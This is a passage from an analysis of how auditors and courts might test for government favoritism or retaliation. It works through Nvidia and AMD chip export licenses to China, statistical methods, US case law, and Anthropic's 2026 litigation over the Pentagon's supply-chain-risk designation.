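|---|---|
| Seller, buyer, chip and quantity approved | Yes, for the largest buyers |
| Quantity requested | The total, and Nvidia's request to sell 445,000 chips to Tencent |
| Filing date | December 19, 2025, for the Tencent request |
| Decision date | None, but the Bureau's tables are dated May 11, 2026 |
| Risk that the chips will be diverted | "Low" on every application |
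| Status of approved licenses | "Approved, not shipped" |
| Refused, returned, withdrawn and pending applications | No list or count |

According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on a local news site, officials approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about 26 percent of the 3,444,160 requested. A financial analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) interpreted the overall figures as officials approving "about one out of every four". That is true of chips but not necessarily of applications, because officials can approve an application for fewer chips than the seller wanted.

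They seem to have done so often. This table uses the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), which account for about two-thirds of the total.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported |
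| Baidu | 43,000 | None reported |
| BYD | 4,000 | None reported |
| DiDi | None reported | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None reported | 75,000 |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials limited how many chips each seller could supply to each buyer. If so, the share of requested chips that officials approved is weak evidence of favoritism. Under the same limit, a seller that asked for 445,000 chips would get 17 percent of them, while one that asked for 75,000 would get them all.

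The status "approved, not shipped" was correct as of May 11, but some chips shipped later. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs the Bureau, testified in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Several Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200 chips each.

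The wait between approval and shipment may have come from China rather than from American officials, because China also has to let the chips in. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that most of the chips the United States allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland. An auditor should therefore measure the wait until the Bureau approves the license, not until the chips arrive.

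The measured length of a review also depends on the starting date. Nvidia told CNBC that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year". But officials had approved some chips for Tencent by the date of the Bureau's tables, only 143 days after Nvidia's Tencent application. Nvidia may have been counting from earlier talks or including licenses that came later.

### A test that full records would allow

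With the missing dates and cases, an auditor could test whether officials favored Nvidia over AMD, or the reverse.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | One application for one chip model and one buyer, linked to any earlier version that the Bureau returned |
| Start of the clock | The day the Bureau registered the application, or January 15, 2026, if later |
| End of the clock | Approval, refusal or withdrawal, or the day the data end |
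| Chip class | Chips within the performance limits of the January 2026 rule |
| Destination | Mainland China |
| Buyer type | The same buyer if possible, otherwise one in the same industry with the same military-list status |

The January date is there because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on processing power and memory speed. Nvidia's Tencent application arrived 27 days before the Federal Register published that rule. If AMD filed on the day of publication and officials approved both applications on the same day, Nvidia would appear to have waited almost four weeks longer. The auditor should still report the wait from the original filing date, in case officials had begun work on some applications before the rule was published.

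A buyer's military-list status is whether it was on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies on the day of the license decision. Inquisitr noted that some buyers were added to the list only after officials had approved their licenses. Using today's list would therefore make those approvals look more lenient than they were.

The best comparisons are between Nvidia and AMD applications for the same buyer, because the buyer's military ties and record of compliance are then the same. A version of the Cox model can make all these comparisons at once:

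h(t) = h_b(t) × exp(β₁N + β₂Q + β₃M)

Here N is 1 for Nvidia and 0 for AMD, Q is the logarithm of the number of chips requested, and M is the number of required documents missing at filing. Each buyer b has its own baseline hazard h_b(t). If exp(β₁) were 2, officials would approve Nvidia's pending applications at twice the rate of AMD's for the same buyer, after allowing for order size and missing documents. A buyer that only one of the two companies applied to supply adds nothing to the estimate of β₁.

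That requirement leaves very few cases, since Tencent and ByteDance are the only buyers in the list above with approvals from both sellers. If the seller made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that Nvidia's license came first both times. Even an auditor who had named Nvidia in advance as the favored seller would need at least five shared buyers, with Nvidia first for all of them, to meet the usual 5 percent threshold. If officials approved several licenses in one batch, five buyers would be too few.

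The approved quantities allow another check. If 75,000 was the limit for everyone, each approval should equal the number requested or 75,000, whichever is smaller. Baidu's 43,000 and BYD's 4,000 fit this rule if Nvidia requested exactly those amounts. If it requested more, officials need to explain why they approved less. They would also need to explain approving more than 75,000 for one favored seller. The four approvals for Tencent and ByteDance show no sign of favoritism on quantity, since officials allowed each seller the same number. The limit may have changed later, because James put each buyer's allowance at up to 100,000.

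The auditor has one reported event to investigate. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If he gave the same instruction for AMD's chip, he was carrying out a policy. If he didn't, and Nvidia's approvals sped up relative to AMD's from the date of his instruction, that would suggest favoritism.

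Every application in the records had the same risk rating, so an auditor can't use the rating as a control to explain why officials treated some applications differently from others. The rating may also be inaccurate, since Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts". An auditor would need a separate measure of risk, such as whether each company named in an application had a working office.

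Adding other destinations would complicate the test further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement in November for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A sudden rise in applications for those countries would reflect the rule, not a change in how officials treat any seller.

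### What a list of approvals cannot show

The published figures do not show what happened to about 2.56 million of the requested chips. Officials may have refused some of these requests, returned others, reduced many to the limit and left the rest pending. AMD's approvals in the list above add up to 300,000 chips, which would be three-quarters of its request if it asked to sell 400,000 but 15 percent if it asked to sell two million. Because the list does not include how many chips AMD or Nvidia requested, it is consistent with favoritism toward either company or with no favoritism.

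Even with dates, the list would not be a fair measure of speed because it omits pending applications. It also doesn't show when officials rejected a buyer for one seller and accepted it for another. The records stop in May, but approvals continued afterward. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE was among the latest buyers to gain approval. If its application was already pending in May, it should count as a long review, but the published list would omit it.

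The committee may be able to fill some of these gaps. A Bureau spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The most useful addition would be a list of every application, including those the Bureau returned, showing the registration date, the final date and each department's recommendation.

### When a company pays for its license

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from sales in China of two less powerful chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for export licenses. Some members of Congress raised concerns about President Trump's approval of these chips and his negotiation of export control terms with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. To judge whether the two companies got special treatment, an auditor would ask whether another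 seller with a similar chip could have gotten the same terms.

Other sellers probably had no rule to follow to get the 2025 arrangement, since Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia and AMD agreed to the same percentage, so the arrangement is not evidence that officials favored one over the other, but officials may have favored both over exporters who never got such an offer. The 2018 export control law also forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application. If officials approved the licenses because of the payments, they may have acted for a reason the rules don't allow.

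The 2026 terms look more like a rule open to all. The Bureau published them, and they apply to any chip below the performance limits. AMD's specifications put the MI325X at about 20,900 on the government's measure of processing power, just under the limit of 21,000, while the H200 is far below it. Officials may have set the limit with AMD's chip in mind, which would suggest they weren't only trying to help Nvidia. The government collects its share as a tariff. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that chips made abroad must enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25 percent duty, before they can go to China. A seller that pays this duty is meeting a published condition, so payment alone is not a sign of favoritism.

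The conditions can still be easier for one seller to meet. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that China may import no more than half as many chips as are sold in the United States. If officials apply this limit to each chip model, a company with large American sales can export more. AMD's 300,000 approved chips would then require American sales of at least 600,000 MI325X chips, if the limit applies to approvals and not just to shipments. Sellers have to report their American shipments when they apply, so the Bureau should have the number. If AMD's sales were lower, officials either applied the limit only to shipments or relaxed it for AMD, and the auditor could learn from Nvidia's file whether they did the same for Nvidia.

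## Deciding whether a statistical gap shows favoritism or retaliation

Suppose an auditor has complete records and finds that a developer's reviews slowed sharply after it quarreled with the government. The slowdown justifies suspicion but does not yet establish retaliation.

Suppose officials retaliate after 10 of 100 such quarrels. Reviews slow sharply in four of those 10 cases and in nine of the other 90. A slowdown is four times as likely when officials retaliate (40 percent against 10 percent), but only four of the 13 developers with slowed reviews have suffered retaliation. A slowdown therefore raises the probability of retaliation from 10 percent to about 31 percent, so an innocent explanation is still more likely.

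The general rule uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if officials retaliated than if they didn't. Here it is 4, so 1-to-9 odds of retaliation become 4-to-9 odds.

The starting figure of 10 percent is a judgment, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same slowdown would raise a 2 percent probability to about 8 percent and a 30 percent probability to about 63 percent, so an auditor should show the result for several starting figures. A significance test can't supply the likelihood ratio because it only measures how often chance would produce a slowdown this large. A slowdown that chance would produce 5 percent of the time is still weak evidence if retaliating officials would produce one only 10 percent of the time, since the ratio is then 2.

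Documents can move the probability of retaliation much further. Suppose a search of officials' messages would turn up hostile remarks about the developer in 60 percent of retaliation cases and 10 percent of other cases. Finding such remarks would raise the probability from 31 percent to about 73 percent, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to about 16 percent.

Hostile messages are the strongest evidence when the people who made the decision wrote them before making it. A departure from procedure is informative if officials followed the procedure for other firms, so the auditor needs those firms' files. Officials who keep changing their reasons may be hiding the real one, although lawyers also drop weak arguments in good faith. A threat is useful because it has a date and a condition, so the auditor can check whether officials carried it out when the firm failed to meet the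 condition.

### What a firm has to prove in court

American courts have several tests for unfair treatment, and timing or approval data play a different part in each.

A single firm can sue for unequal treatment even if it belongs to no legally protected group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a homeowner said her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. She said the village was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit. The village gave in after three months, and the Supreme Court let her sue over the delay. A firm making this kind of claim must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position, without a rational basis. Review times can show the difference in treatment, but almost any plausible safety concern counts as a rational basis. The Supreme Court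 also ruled in 2008 that public employees can't bring these claims against their employers, partly because personnel decisions depend on individual judgment. Government lawyers could argue that AI release reviews also depend on individual judgment and should be exempt too.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows why comparators matter. Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses suspected that prosecutors had selected them by race. As evidence, they showed that the defendants in all 24 similar cases their lawyers' office had closed in 1991 were Black. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to obtain the government's files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. Similarly, a list of one developer's slow reviews doesn't show whether competitors' similar models were cleared faster. Courts may require less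 evidence in a regulatory case, since they are especially reluctant to question prosecutors, but a developer that can name a competitor's similar model with a faster clearance has a much better chance of getting documents.

A claim of retaliation for speech depends partly on what officials would have done without the speech. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board dropped a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court required the teacher to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

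A slowdown that begins days after a critical speech helps with the first step, and a comparison with similar firms that stayed silent helps with the second. Timing is much weaker evidence if the slowdown begins long after the speech or was already planned before it. In a 2001 employment case, the Supreme Court found that a gap of 20 months between a complaint and a punishment suggested no connection at all, and that an employer's carrying out an existing plan is no evidence of retaliation.

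Officials can also pressure a firm through its business partners. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York insurance regulator who allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional coercion if the allegations were true. An auditor could look for similar pressure in AI by checking whether cloud companies' own permits or investigations moved faster after they dropped a developer that officials disliked.

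An agency's delay can be unlawful whatever the motive. Judges usually assess it using the six TRAC factors, which come from a 1984 case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The first five are whether the time taken follows a "rule of reason", whether Congress set a deadline, whether health or welfare is at stake, what other work would suffer if the agency hurried, and how much the delay hurts those waiting. The sixth is that a court doesn't need to find any impropriety to rule the delay unlawful.

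Timing data are more useful here than in any of the other tests, but a slow agency can still win. In 1991, the same court declined to speed up a company's generic drug applications even though the FDA had missed a legal deadline, because moving one company to the front of the queue would only push the others back. The judges added that an agency would find it hard to defend its priorities if it had singled someone out for bad treatment. A count of how many later filings the agency decided first could be evidence of such treatment.

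A developer that wins such a case usually gets a deadline for the decision, not an approval. AI developers may be unable to get even a deadline. Congress exempted export licensing from the statute that firms normally use to challenge delay, and officials could argue that a voluntary release review doesn't require them to make any decision.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of how judges weigh this kind of evidence. The main public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow "all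 lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal determinations followed on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

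Anthropic argued that officials had punished it for its public stance on AI safety, given it no chance to respond, and misused laws meant for saboteurs. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. It pointed out that the company had promoted AI safety for years and that officials had acted only when it rejected the term. Officials had also kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which the government said would make little sense if they objected to his speech.

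On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation. She relied on all four kinds of document described above.

- **Officials' words.** Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon's only risk analysis, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
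- **Procedure.** Pentagon rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Letters to Congress also omitted the required discussion of milder measures.
- **Changing reasons.** On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future versions.
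- **Threats.** Hegseth had threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. His alternative threat, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, implied that the company was essential to national security.

The dates mattered because officials had moved unusually fast. Michael's memo was dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the formal designation came a day later. Lin contrasted this with a case where the Supreme Court had accepted a decision made after six weeks of reconsideration. An auditor who looks only for long waits would miss evidence of unusual speed.

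Lin had no other supplier to compare with Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns, so nobody knows how he would have treated one that refused without publicity. Lin instead compared Anthropic's treatment with how it had been treated before, when it kept the same restrictions for two years while receiving a top-secret clearance and consistent praise.

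The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, two to one, on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table draws on Lin's order and on the passages of the appeals court's opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What did the law cover? | An "adversary" who may commit sabotage | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
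| Why did officials act? | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version | Yes, by training new versions |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, because Anthropic could have corrected errors | No, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed |
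| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest, because each court applied a different law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges did disagree about why officials acted, and some of the evidence fits either view. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here". Lin saw this as inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage, and it probably is. But officials would also behave this way if they were using the designation to force a concession, in which case they might have treated a silent supplier the same way.

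The breadth of the ban is better evidence of punishment. A disagreement over military contracts doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier couldn't do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could have chosen another vendor. Eight other agencies issued orders to stop using Claude, most within hours of the president's post, but their speed adds little evidence of punishment because the orders reflect one decision by the president, not eight separate judgments about Anthropic.

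Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the broader law also required deceptive or subversive acts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

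Neither ruling decides whether the June export controls were retaliation. Lin's findings are a reason to start with a probability of retaliation above 10 percent when judging later decisions about Anthropic. This reason is stronger for the Pentagon's decisions than for the Commerce Department's.

### Should outsiders defer on national security?

Officials may know things about a model that a judge or journalist doesn't, and a judge who wrongly overrules them could put lives at risk. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. At a May hearing, two of the judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block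 US Supply-Risk Label*.

Not all of the Pentagon's supporters want courts to defer to it completely. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, thought in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product, but agreed with her that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, saw the case as a warning about officials who accuse businesses of being security threats on flimsy grounds.

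Officials deserve considerable deference on how dangerous a model is, but less on whether they treated two equally dangerous models alike. The second question depends more on the officials' own test results and dates than on expertise in weapons or hacking. Getting an independent person access to those records is difficult.

A judge can read classified records in private, but the developer can't point out mistakes in evidence it hasn't seen. The D.C. Circuit has partly addressed this problem in other cases. In August 2026, it held in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai that officials who want to label a company a security risk must normally first show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Lin concluded that this step could have prevented an error in Anthropic's case, because Michael's memo was wrong about how much control the company had over installed models. Secrecy was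 no obstacle in Anthropic's case, since the government eventually filed its entire record publicly.

Inspectors general can examine many cases at once, including those of developers that never complained, and can publish totals without revealing secrets. But they work inside the executive branch, where the defense secretary can stop an audit on security grounds. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

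Congressional committees are more independent of the agencies and can obtain information such as the chip license records released in November. But a committee led by the president's party may not ask, and officials may give inadequate answers. Hegseth sent six identical letters about Anthropic to committees without the explanation that the law required, and the committees did not ask for more.

If officials give a classified reason for a decision, an auditor who cannot see the evidence should say so and express less confidence in the conclusion. The most useful step is to ask an inspector general or judge to check whether the reason existed before the decision and whether officials applied it to other firms.

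### A scale for reporting results

Auditors need consistent wording, or one will write "possible favoritism" where another writes "bias" about the same evidence. This scale sets the minimum level of proof for each conclusion.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No usable comparison | Nothing beyond a complaint, a long wait or an incomplete list of cases |
| Gap found | All known cases, including pending and withdrawn ones, with the same review clock for every firm, and a difference that chance would rarely produce |
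| Unexplained gap | The gap remains after comparing similar cases, checking earlier trends and running placebo tests, and a hidden difference would have to be implausibly strong to explain it |
| Selective treatment likely | An unexplained gap, or a clear break from how officials had treated the same firm, plus at least two independent kinds of document pointing the same way and an official explanation that fails a factual check |
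| Selective treatment shown | Records or testimony from the people who decided show that the firm's identity, speech or political ties changed the result, officials have had a chance to reply, and the evidence rules out the same decision for a permitted reason |

The grade should apply to one decision at a time. The published records on Nvidia's and AMD's chip licenses belong under "no usable comparison", because they lack decision dates and refusals. The study of tariff exemptions found a gap linked to political contributions, but that gap does not yet count as unexplained because the researchers did not adjust for ownership of Chinese subsidiaries. The IRS audits support the top grade for the claim that officials selected groups by name, but not for the broader claim that they treated conservative groups worse than liberal groups with similar political activity.

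The government-wide ban on Anthropic fits the grade "selective treatment likely". Judge Lin's findings would justify the top grade, but appeals could still change the result, and the D.C. Circuit has interpreted the motive differently. The exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems deserves a lower grade, because Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a plausible explanation. It stays at "no usable comparison" because no other supplier refused the term and an appeals court accepted the official reason.

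Favoritism will usually be harder to show than retaliation. Much of the evidence about Anthropic became public because the company sued, but a favored firm has no reason to sue, and its competitors may never learn what it received. An auditor who suspects favoritism may have only an unexplained gap until an inspector general or a congressional committee obtains officials' messages.

When a study finds no gap, the auditor can report "no sign of selective treatment" only if the study had enough cases to detect a difference large enough to matter. The auditor should also state how large that difference is. Three reviews from each of two firms would be too few, so the correct grade would still be "no usable comparison".
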